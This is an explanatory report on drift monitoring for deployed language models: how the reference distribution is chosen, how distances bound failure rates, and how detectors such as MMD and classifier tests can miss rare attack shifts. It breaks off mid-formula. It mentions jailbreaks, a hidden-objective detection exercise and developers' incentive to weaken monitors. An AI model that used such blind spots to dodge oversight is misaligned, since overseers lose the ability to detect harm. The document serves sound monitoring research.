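# Choosing the reference distribution against which AI deployment drift is measured

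## What does drift mean for a model trained on text from the whole web?

Drift monitoring compares the inputs a deployed AI system receives now, its live traffic, with a stored sample of inputs. It is meant to show whether the system still faces the kind of input on which somebody judged it safe. The stored sample, and the population it represents, is called the reference distribution, or the reference. Drift monitoring was developed for machine-learning systems that do one job, and their training data are an obvious reference. A large language model learns from text gathered across the web and then does thousands of jobs. Its training data are too broad to be a useful reference, so somebody has to choose a narrower one, and what an alarm means depends on that choice.

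Suppose a company's safety assessment in March finds that its chat assistant gives a harmful answer in about 1 of every 1,000 conversations about health and 1 of every 100,000 about anything else. The testers expect health to make up 2% of conversations, so they estimate an overall rate of about 3 in 100,000, well under the company's ceiling of 10 in 100,000. Over the summer, a clinic-booking app adds the assistant, and by September health makes up 20% of conversations. The model still answers any given question as it did in March, but the overall rate is now about 21 in 100,000, twice the ceiling, and the company has to decide whether the March assessment still applies.

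In practice, that person would not have the September rate. To find it, somebody would have to judge a large number of real answers, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from Dolin and colleagues that such labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Inputs are available without labels, which makes it appealing to monitor them and treat a change in them as a sign that the old evidence may no longer hold.

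### A population and a single input

A distribution is a set of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a joint probability P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, where a label is the category or right answer for an input. For someone who monitors only inputs, drift is a difference between P(X) in live traffic and P(X) in the reference, so it is a property of a population of inputs and not of a single conversation.

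"Out of distribution" describes a single input that the reference distribution would be unlikely to produce, so the phrase has meaning only when the reference is named. For example, a question about a child's fever would be ordinary in a sample of general chat but very unusual in a sample of tax queries.

A test for drift takes two samples, one from the reference and one from live traffic, measures how far apart they are, and asks how often a gap that large would appear by chance if both came from the same source. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Lang and colleagues describe a common way of grading such detectors: set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count the unfamiliar ones that slip through. A detector with that setting flags one familiar input in twenty on a day when nothing has changed.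 (An engineer can still build a drift test out of it, by watching whether the share of flags climbs above 5%.)

In the March example, the detector would probably not flag the September health questions, because the testers' sample also included health questions. Each new question resembles those in the sample, and only their share has changed. The detector can also correctly flag an input when the population has not changed in any way that matters, such as when one user pastes in a page of transliterated Sumerian.

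### Why the pretraining corpus fails as a reference

Lang and colleagues' standard case is a dialogue system with a finite list of intents, the things a customer might want done. One dataset they describe, CLINIC150, has 150 intents, plus 1,200 queries that fall outside all of them. Engineers train such a system on part of a dataset, measure its accuracy on a part they held back, and treat the whole as representative of what customers will type. This relies on what Lang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution. When live traffic departs from the training data, it therefore also departs from the data used to measure the error rate, so a drift alarm is direct evidence about whether that error rate still holds.

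For a general-purpose language model, no single dataset is at once what the model learned from, what the testers tested it on and what users send. The developer pretrains the model on web text, trains it further on a much smaller set of prompts and responses, and tests its safety on a third set. The public then uses it for whatever it likes.

Lang and colleagues nevertheless kept the old definition, describing out-of-distribution inputs to large language models as those that deviate significantly from the training data. A year later, in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) concluded that defining such inputs for a language model is "very difficult, if not impossible" in general, because the corpora are so large that it is hard to define what data the developer did *not* use, and because the model generates text, which adds a further complication. Practice at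 the time fits that view. Of the six packages of guardrails (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) they compared, they credited only one with handling out-of-distribution inputs.

If the whole web were the reference distribution, a test that scored inputs one at a time would pass almost all live inputs, because almost any text resembles something on the web, whether it is a recipe, a court filing, a Python error message, or a threat. A test that compared populations would report drift on the first day of deployment and every day after, because the web consists largely of pages that people wrote for other people to read, while chat traffic consists largely of requests.

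Even a perfect comparison with the pretraining data would not show whether a model will handle a request safely. The web contains a good deal of text about making poisons, so a request for a poison may fall well within the pretraining distribution. Whether the model refuses depends largely on what the developer did after pretraining. Lang and colleagues point out one real boundary, the corpus's cutoff date, after which new tasks and events keep appearing. The cutoff matters for whether answers are up to date, but it helps little with safety, because people ask about new events in much the same words as they asked about old ones.

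People outside the company cannot even see the corpus. Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into models and their data among the obstacles to monitoring, and cite trade secrets and legal exposure as reasons developers don't disclose more. They also describe an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. An outside auditor who wanted to use pretraining data as a reference would usually lack that access too.

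The problem is still open in recent literature. Rao and colleagues' report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Their chapter on whether a system continues to work as intended lists detecting drift as a "barrier", a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. It lists establishing baselines and thresholds as a "gap", a matter that is under-explored or has had too little attention. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and whether anyone had established a performance baseline. This is evidence of what practitioners find hard, not an experimental result. The two entries are connected, because detecting drift requires a baseline to compare against. Rao and colleagues again quote Dolin and colleagues on the difficulty of detecting changes in the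 data between the "pre- and post-deployment time points". Everyone knows which pre-deployment data that means for a dialogue system with 150 intents, but for a language model it could mean several different datasets.

Dong and colleagues say that defining out-of-distribution inputs becomes feasible once one considers a specific real-world use. An input is then out of distribution if it is irrelevant to the task or far from typical inputs. The reference distribution therefore has to come from a description of how people will use the system, and safety engineers have long experience writing such descriptions.

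### The context that a safety case names

In a safety case, a developer lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that its system is safe enough for a stated context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative example, it is unacceptable for an event that kills at least 1,000 people to have a yearly chance of one in ten million or more. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, such as test results or red-team reports. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

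Scope is the part of a safety case that drift threatens. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the system and its intended deployment, list which changes to either would call for an updated case, and record any expiry date and assumptions, including assumptions about how people will use the system. They add that developers should keep updating the safety case after release, because unexpected use can create new risks and real-world information can invalidate the developer's risk assessment.

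Naming a context matters because the same machine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A single safety argument that didn't specify the setting would miss one or both of these precautions.

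The idea is most developed for self-driving vehicles. Their engineers write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road type, speed limit, weather and time of day, under which the vehicle should work properly. They argue that the vehicle is safe within that domain and make few promises about it elsewhere.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending this to AI in general. Khlaaf points out that a vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm, and that aviation regulators certify particular designs rather than aircraft in general. She argues that without a stated domain, a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risks is "intractable". She replaces road types and weather with a taxonomy under five headings: the field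 of application (17 of them, from arts to law to health), the users and other people involved, the part of the system through which harm could come, the protected characteristics of those it might affect, and the assets at stake. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

An operational design domain would help someone who monitors drift, since it supplies categories for sorting live traffic. But it would not be enough. It lists permitted conditions and usually leaves out how often each will occur, and in the March example the frequencies caused all the damage. Keeping a chat user on topic is also much harder than keeping a car on the highway.

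McDermid and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of frontier developers, chiefly Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from around the end of 2024 and found that context of use was "largely lacking". The developers assessed what a model could do, such as help with a cyberattack, largely apart from any particular setting. A safety engineer used to failure rates of one in a million would be alarmed by jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues argue that whether this alarm is justified depends on the context, which the frameworks largely leave out. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) describes the same problem for engineers who want to put a general-purpose model into a clinical assistant or a self-driving car, because the complexity of such components can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of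 established assurance methods.

Buhl and colleagues had already argued otherwise. They write that a safety case for a frontier model does not have to name a specific use, and that the right context will often be widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. This fairly describes how companies release chat models, and an assessment based on a narrower context would be worse. But such a broad context makes drift hard to identify, because it includes every use. If the scope is "anyone with a free account, for any purpose", then the jump in health questions from 2% to 20% falls within it, and the March assessment nominally still applies even though the rate of harm is twice what is permitted.

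The developer can avoid this by recording the mix of use that the evidence assumed, as Buhl and colleagues' provision for assumptions allows. A reference distribution is a sample that represents this assumed mix. It makes the statement "this assessment covers general use" specific enough to be proved false. It also defines the population that a safety claim covers. A safety claim is a testable statement that the system is safe enough in a stated context, for example that a rate of harm stays below a ceiling.

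### A domain in words and a domain in numbers

Even a careful description of the context may not match the system's behaviour. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in human terms, such as rain or road markings, while a learned system works on arrays of numbers and may divide up the world differently. Their examples include a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition model labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They think that making the human description more precise does not fix this and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the model to find the domain in which it works, then build detectors based on that domain, though they are unsure whether this is feasible.

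Their examples come from vision, but text has the same problem. Dong and colleagues note that small changes in wording that only slightly alter the meaning can significantly reduce a language model's performance. The model may therefore handle two prompts very differently even though a person would file them under the same topic, and a monitor that counts topics will miss the difference. A monitor that works on the model's internal numbers might detect it, but would also flag changes of style that have no bearing on safety. Whoever picks a reference also has to pick how to describe the inputs, and neither topics nor internal numbers are obviously the right choice.

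### What goes into the sample

A chat model's input includes the latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, the instructions that the company or an app builder placed at the start, and any files the user attached. Lang and colleagues argue that detectors for dialogue systems in general should take account of earlier turns. For example, "Yes, go on" is an ordinary message, and whether it is risky depends entirely on what came before it.

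An agent, a model that acts through software tools, also reads what its tools return, such as web pages, search results, files and command output. In a long task, this material can be far longer than anything the user typed, and strangers wrote much of it. Which pages the agent opens next also depends on its own earlier steps, so a company that swaps in a new model may see its live traffic change while its users keep asking for the same things. Rao and colleagues quote Naihin and colleagues as saying that "both the agents and the operational environment are subject to change". A reference that holds only user messages would miss most of this.

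Four kinds of sample could serve as the reference. Early-deployment traffic consists of inputs the developer recorded during a chosen period, either soon after release or while the previous model was deployed. Post-training data are the prompts and responses the developer used after pretraining to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A safety evaluation set is the fixed collection of prompts or tasks testers used to gather the safety evidence. Red-team prompts come from people or programs trying to make the system fail.

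## What must a drift measurement hold constant to bear on a safety claim?

A developer tests a model on one set of inputs and then makes a claim about another. Let P be the distribution that the test inputs came from and Q the distribution of live traffic. The argument that connects them runs like this:

1. On inputs from P, the model failed at a rate of r.
2. In deployment, the inputs come from Q.
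3. Q is close to P.
4. Therefore the model fails at a rate of about r in deployment.

Drift detection is meant to support step 3. It can do so only if the reference is P, the distribution that produced the evidence, and often the reference is something else. Suppose the testers measured the failure rate on prompts they wrote in the spring, while the monitor compares live traffic with the first month after release. If there is no alarm, live traffic still resembles that first month. But if the first month looked nothing like the test prompts, the claim was poorly supported at release and will remain so however long traffic holds steady. An alarm would also be ambiguous, because traffic might have moved towards the test prompts.

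Somebody who uses the first month of deployment as the reference needs an argument that connects that month to the evidence for the safety claim. They could measure how much the month's prompts differed from the test prompts, reweight the test results to match the month's mix of topics, or grade a sample of the model's answers from that month and use those grades as the evidence.

The importance of step 3 depends on what else the safety case contains. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for frontier models tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only part of the argument. If a safety case relies on test results alone, a change in traffic can undermine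 all of it.

### The model, the grader and the surroundings

Steps 1 to 4 also assume that the model's chance of failing on any particular input stays the same. When the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output does not, statisticians call it covariate shift, a term associated with a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

That assumption can fail for a language model if the developer updates the model or changes the grader (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure). It can also fail if the monitor's log leaves out part of the input, such as an app builder's instructions, because two inputs that look identical in the log may then carry very different risks.

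In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replay the openings of real conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They fix the grading instructions before the comparison and run the same graders on live traffic after release. They count failures per 100,000 turns and grade only the final turn, so their figures are not comparable with a rate per conversation. They exclude business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts best describe the remaining traffic.

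For one model, GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently, and less from changes in the conversations. This evidence covers one release from one company, but a monitor that tracked only the conversations would have missed the main source of those errors.

### How far a failure rate can move

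Total variation distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum, over all possible inputs, of the absolute difference between an input's share under P and its share under Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. In the March example, health questions went from 2% to 20% of traffic and everything else fell from 98% to 80%. If the mix within each group stayed the same, the distance is half of 0.18 + 0.18, which is 0.18.

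This distance limits how much a failure rate can change. Write h(x) for the chance that the model's answer to input x counts as a failure. The failure rate under each distribution is the average of h, weighted by how common each input is, so the difference between the two rates is

r(Q) − r(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · h(x).

There is only one h in this formula because the model and the grader are unchanged. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the model always fails on inputs that became more common and never fails on inputs that became rarer. It then equals the total share that the more common inputs gained. The shares in each distribution add up to 1, so the gains equal the losses, and each equals half the sum of the absolute differences. That is the total variation distance. The same reasoning applies to a fall in the rate, so

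|r(Q) − r(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

When a harm is rare, even a small difference between test inputs and live traffic can undermine a safety claim. Suppose testers measure 14.5 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the claim sets a ceiling of 30. A monitor later measures a distance of 0.009 between the test inputs and live traffic. That distance could add 900 failures per 100,000, raising the live rate to about 914, thirty times the ceiling. This would happen if 0.9% of traffic were a new kind of request on which the model failed every time. To guarantee the ceiling, the distance would have to be no more than 15.5 in 100,000, or about 0.00016.

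The bound tightens if the developer can rule out the extreme case of a model that fails every time. If the failure rate on every kind of request is at most m, the overall rate can rise by no more than m times the distance. With a distance of 0.009, the ceiling would hold as long as the model failed no more than about 1.7% of the time on any kind of request. In the March example, a distance of 0.18 was compatible with a rise of 18,000 per 100,000, but the actual rise was about 18, because even on health questions the model failed only once in 1,000. However, nobody can know m without testing every kind of request that appears in live traffic, including the new ones.

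A distance of 0.00016 is also too small to measure in practice. If an analyst draws two samples of 10,000 conversations from the same distribution and sorts them into 20 equally common topics, chance alone produces an apparent distance of about 0.025. Reducing that noise to 0.00016 would take about 250 million conversations per sample. Even then, the analyst would be measuring the distance between topics, which can be much smaller than the distance between inputs. For example, health questions might stay at 20% of traffic while people switch from asking about diets to asking about overdoses.

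A rare harm may therefore no longer be rare even if there is no alarm, because a change too small to detect could multiply its rate many times over. An alarm also doesn't mean that the rate has risen. If health questions had fallen from 20% to 2%, the distance would still have been 0.18, but the assistant would have become safer.

### What learning theory adds

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied the same inference for classifiers. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted for a new user. Their first theorem limits the filter's error on the new email by the sum of three things: its error on the old email, the distance between the two distributions, and the extent to which the two sides disagree about what counts as spam. The last term corresponds to a changed grader. (Their distance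 is twice the total variation distance, so their bound is looser than the one above.)

They saw two problems with this distance. It is impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it is too strict because it reflects differences on every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

One way to measure drift is to consider only the differences between distributions that a limited class of classifiers can detect. An engineer can estimate this distance by labelling old inputs 0 and new inputs 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the classifier does, the closer the distributions are by this measure. This requires no labels of harm. However, the resulting bound on error under the new distribution also includes an allowance for sampling error and a term for how well the best single classifier could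 do on both distributions, which can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

The sampling allowance alone is too large for rare harms. A very simple class of classifiers might have a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10. With a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance in the formula at 95% confidence is about 0.07, or 7,000 per 100,000. The theory helps show which quantities matter, but it cannot support a ceiling of 30 per 100,000.

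### Alarms tied to harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should measure whether the system is doing more harm, rather than how far the distribution has moved. Many shifts are benign, meaning performance barely suffers, and an alarm about one wastes money and delays deployment. They are also sceptical of assuming covariate shift. In medical diagnosis, a flu season changes how common a disease is, but a mutation can change its symptoms as well.

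The method starts with a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Before deployment, it computes an upper confidence limit on the average loss under the reference distribution. During deployment, it updates a lower confidence limit on the live average as the true answers arrive. It raises an alarm when the live lower limit exceeds the reference upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits remain valid however often someone checks them, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level. An ordinary test repeated every day would accumulate false alarms. The method also works with an absolute threshold, which suits a safety claim that sets a ceiling.

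In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently pushed the error rate past a tolerance of 10 percentage points, although this arguably looked like the mildest change to a human. Ranking the distortions by appearance would therefore have been a poor way to predict which ones exceeded the tolerance.

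When tested, an existing method that looks for any departure from a stable stream of data behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. When the data had already shifted before monitoring began, the method did not detect the problem because it had no outside benchmark to compare with. A monitor that takes its reference from live traffic can fail in the same way, because traffic that was dangerous from the first day will look normal.

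Another advantage of tracking harm is that serious problems show up sooner. With the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay before an alarm shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

However, labels of harm are slow and costly to get, as in the March example. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires true labels, though they can arrive late. A spam filter gets labels when users move messages out of the junk folder. A chat assistant that gives bad medical advice may get a label only when somebody falls ill, or may never get one.

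The shortage is worse for rare harms. In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference points, which left a margin of about 0.025 on the reference error rate. That margin is small enough to detect a 5-point drop in accuracy, but it equals 2,500 errors per 100,000, so checking a ceiling of 30 per 100,000 takes far more labels. If 14 of 100,000 graded live conversations were failures, the 95% upper limit would be about 22 per 100,000, which is under the ceiling. Grading 100,000 conversations is a lot of work, though it is far fewer than the 250 million needed to measure the distance. An automatic grader would make the grading practical, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would add about 100 false failures per 100,000, far more than the 14 real ones.

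Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose having an automatic grader label many inputs and people label a few. They correct the automatic grader's average using the difference between its labels and the human labels on the small set. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the automatic grader is poor, but a better grader makes it more precise.

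They tried this on a small language model that answered benchmark questions, with 1 human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they introduced questions that the model could not answer, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, about 3,500 questions late. A monitor that used only the human labels raised one at step 530, so the gain was modest. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no labels never raised an alarm during the period they studied.

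Their monitor also tracks the average error since deployment began, so it can miss a recent problem that follows a long good record. If an assistant had 14.5 failures per 100,000 for eleven months and 100 per 100,000 in the twelfth, with equal traffic each month, the average would be about 22, still below a ceiling of 30.

A developer can use a change in the inputs to decide which conversations to grade first, but only the grading bears on the safety claim.

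### Four kinds of claim

A ceiling on a failure rate is a claim about an average, so the reference distribution must contain each kind of use in the right proportion. Wrong proportions make the average wrong, even if testers examined every kind of use carefully.

A coverage claim is true if every kind of live input has a tested counterpart, whatever its share of traffic. The reference therefore needs to include every kind of live input, but the proportions don't matter. In the March example, the claim was still true at a distance of 0.18 because the testers had already included health questions. A new kind of use that made up 0.1% of traffic could make the claim false with a distance of only 0.001. For coverage, it is more useful to measure how much live traffic has no close match in the reference.

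Williams and colleagues argue that sampling from real conversations reduces coverage largely to taking a big enough sample and having an audit sensitive enough to find misbehaviour in it. Even a large sample can miss rare uses. A kind of use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a more than one in three chance of being absent from a random sample of 100,000. When they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear, they set a detection threshold of about 3 per 100,000 and made no claim about anything rarer.

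A claim that a system resists attack concerns people who choose inputs to make it fail. They look for inputs on which h is high, so the average of h over ordinary traffic is weak evidence for the claim. A successful attack can be a single conversation among millions, which no test of the whole population would detect. The reference therefore has to contain strong attacks, and there must be some reason to think the search for them was thorough. In its account of safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute treats a red team's failure to break a safeguard as negative evidence, trustworthy only if there is a positive argument that the team was capable and well motivated. Unfamiliar kinds of attack in live traffic count against that argument even if they fail.

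An inability claim is a claim that the system cannot do a dangerous task, however anyone asks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how to argue for such a claim about cyberattacks: identify the ways a model could cause harm, derive proxy tasks from them, decide how to test the model on those tasks, and use the results to argue that it lacks the capability. Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in this template rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

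Input drift hardly affects a claim that a model cannot do something. The claim covers every possible input, so if it is true, it stays true whatever mix of inputs people send. This helps explain why such arguments can do without a description of the traffic. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on frontier safety cases has considered capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment. A user could still disprove the claim by finding a way of asking that the testers missed, but one such conversation is enough, whatever the distribution of inputs.

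Changing the system around a model can change what the model is able to do. A model that cannot carry out an attack through a chat window might manage it with a code interpreter, a web browser and software that lets it retry failed steps. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sample safety case, which includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from prompting and from scaffolding, the software built around a model. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. If the model turns out to be capable of the task, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will resist attack, and that claim depends heavily on what people send.

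## Why does one change in traffic give a different reading against each reference?

A drift score measures how far live traffic is from a reference, but not in which direction. The same change in what people send can raise the score against one reference, lower it against another, and leave it unchanged against a third.

### One assistant, four references

Suppose a chat assistant receives four kinds of input: ordinary chat, long tasks from coding agents, medical questions, and attacks (attempts to get a harmful answer). The company has four samples it could use as the reference. This table shows the percentage of each kind of input in each sample, and how often the model fails on each kind.

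| Kind of input | Early traffic | Post-training data | Evaluation set | Red-team set | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coding agents | 15 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Medical questions | 4.9 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Attacks | 0.1 | 5 | 60 | 90 | 2,000 |

Live traffic starts with the same mix as early traffic and could then change in either of two ways. In the coding shift, coding agents rise from 15% to 35% of traffic and ordinary chat falls to 60%. In the attack shift, attacks rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and ordinary chat falls to 79.1%. The distances below are total variation distances (half the sum of the absolute differences in share), in percentage points.

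| | At the start | After the coding shift | After the attack shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from early traffic | 0 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Distance from post-training data | 30 | 10 | 29.1 |
| Distance from evaluation set | 75 | 75 | 74.1 |
| Distance from red-team set | 90 | 90 | 89.1 |
| Failures per 100,000 inputs | 14.5 | 23.5 | 32.4 |

After the coding shift, a detector that uses early traffic as its reference raises an alarm. One that uses post-training data shows an improvement, because that data already contained a lot of coding and traffic now resembles it more. The distances from the evaluation set and the red-team set do not change, even though a fifth of the traffic is different.

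The readings differ because the distance is the total excess, meaning the percentage points by which some kinds of input are more common in live traffic than in the reference. Live traffic has more chat than the evaluation set (80% against 10%) and more coding agents (15% against 10%). Moving 20 points from chat to coding agents moves excess from one to the other, so the total stays at 75. Live traffic also has more chat than the post-training data, but fewer coding agents. Against that reference, the same move reduces the excess of chat without creating an excess of coding agents, so the distance falls.

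The attack shift moves every reading by only 0.9 points. Three of the four distances fall, because those three references contain more attacks than live traffic does. But the model fails on attacks 400 times as often as on chat, so the overall failure rate more than doubles. If the safety claim allows at most 30 failures per 100,000, only the attack shift violates it. A company that set its alarm at a distance of 5 points from early traffic would investigate the coding shift, which left the claim true, and miss the attack shift.

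No other reference would have made the attack shift look large. The shift moved traffic by 0.9 points, and by the triangle inequality, the traffic's distance from any fixed reference could change by at most that amount.

Smaller shifts have also done more harm in a real experiment. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text and measured how far the output of several models lay from the ChatGPT text used to train the detectors. Text from two small Qwen models lay closest and caused the largest drops in the detectors' performance. The suggested explanation is that nearby text is easier to confuse, which is a different mechanism from a rare but dangerous kind of input. In both cases, though, ranking shifts by size would have put a less harmful one first.

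### Turning conversations into points

The example skips the hardest step by assuming that every conversation comes labeled as one of four kinds and that the failure rate within each kind stays fixed. Real conversations have no such labels, and hardly any two are identical word for word. A total variation distance computed on the raw text would therefore be close to its maximum even for two samples from the same afternoon.

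Engineers therefore use a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred). Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Engineers can then treat each conversation as a point in space and compare two sets of points. Researchers used pre-trained networks in this way before there were chat assistants. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shifts in data and got the best results by applying statistical tests to the features that a pre-trained classifier extracted.

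The embedding determines which differences affect the reading. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a drift-monitoring library, warns that a test on embeddings is strictly speaking no longer a test of the inputs, because the network's training shapes what it extracts. An embedding that groups texts by subject might place an attacker's question about a nerve agent very close to a chemistry student's, and the test would miss the attack shift almost entirely.

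*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of representing text on three datasets and deliberately changed the mix of categories in two of them. Word2Vec, an older method built on single words, responded poorly to drift. BERT, an early language model, did well in some settings and badly in others. The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models all did well, but none of the three was consistently best. The categories were of kinds such as newsgroup topics and the groups of people mentioned in online comments, so the results provide little evidence about whether any of these embeddings would separate attacks from ordinary questions.

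### Comparing average similarity

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts with a kernel, a function k that gives a high number for two similar embeddings and a low number for two different ones. For reference inputs x and live inputs y, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, give the formula

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

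E means an average. The first term is the average similarity between two random inputs from the reference, the second is the same for live traffic, and the third compares reference inputs with live ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, an input is on average as similar to the other sample as to its own, and the terms cancel.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. MMD approaches zero when σ is so small that no two texts count as similar, or so large that they all do, so a badly chosen bandwidth can hide a real shift. A popular rule is to set σ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined.

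That rule makes references hard to compare. The median depends on both samples, so each reference gets its own bandwidth σ and therefore its own kernel, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD² values are not comparable across kernels. Readings of 0.05 against the evaluation set and 0.03 against early traffic would not show which reference is closer to live traffic. Recomputing σ every month would also change the scale each time, which an engineer can prevent by fixing σ at release.

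Whether a reading changes depends on the measure as well as the reference, because MMD can change when total variation distance does not. With the simplest kernel, which is 1 when two inputs are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in each kind's share. Against early traffic, it is 0.08 after the coding shift and 0.00016 after the attack shift. The coding shift lowers it from 0.87 to 0.69 against the evaluation set and from 1.46 to 1.26 against the red-team set, while total variation distance does not change against either. MMD² falls because squaring gives the most weight to the largest differences, and the coding shift reduced the large excess of chat.

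### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate a distance can also serve as a statistical test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, take equal numbers of old and new inputs, train the classifier on some of them, measure its accuracy on the rest, and calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

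If nothing has changed, the task is impossible and accuracy stays near 50%. With n test inputs, chance moves it by about 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 inputs.

The accuracy has a direct link to total variation distance. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compare road tests in which self-driving cars met different conditions, and they prove that

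total variation distance = 2 × (accuracy of the best possible classifier − ½).

In the example, the starting distances of 0, 30, 75 and 90 points therefore correspond to best accuracies of 50%, 65%, 87.5% and 95%. Against early traffic, the coding shift raises the best accuracy to 60% and the attack shift to 50.45%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the chance that the test detects a real difference. With false alarms held to 5%, detecting the coding shift 80% of the time requires about 150 test conversations, and detecting the attack shift as often requires about 76,000.

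Those figures assume the best possible classifier. A real one can do no better, so it tends to underestimate the distance. Bischoff and colleagues built a pair of distributions that the best classifier could tell apart 65% of the time. A neural network with too few training samples or too few internal units scored about 50%, as if the distributions were identical. A low score may therefore mean that traffic has not changed, or that little effort went into the classifier. A company that wants to avoid alarms has a reason to put in little effort, so it should probably not be the only one to train the classifier.

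One advantage of the classifier is that an engineer can read the conversations it most confidently labelled as live and see what distinguishes them from the reference. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that a test based on a classifier's accuracy is almost a special case of MMD, with a kernel derived from the classifier. In practice, standard MMD needs someone to choose a measure of similarity in advance, while a classifier learns from the data which differences to use.

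### Counting clusters, and MAUVE

Another approach automatically recreates the categories in the example. Gupta and colleagues run k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, on the embeddings of the reference. They then assign each live input to the nearest cluster and compare the shares. In their tests, sensitivity to drift stopped improving much at about 6 to 10 clusters. With ten clusters, however, the average cluster holds a tenth of the reference, so a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the reference is unlikely to get its own cluster. The method would also assign a completely new kind of request to an existing cluster.

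MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human text, clusters both samples together. Let P be the reference's shares across the clusters and Q the live shares. The next ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P|Q) = Σ P(j) · log[P(j) / Q(j)],

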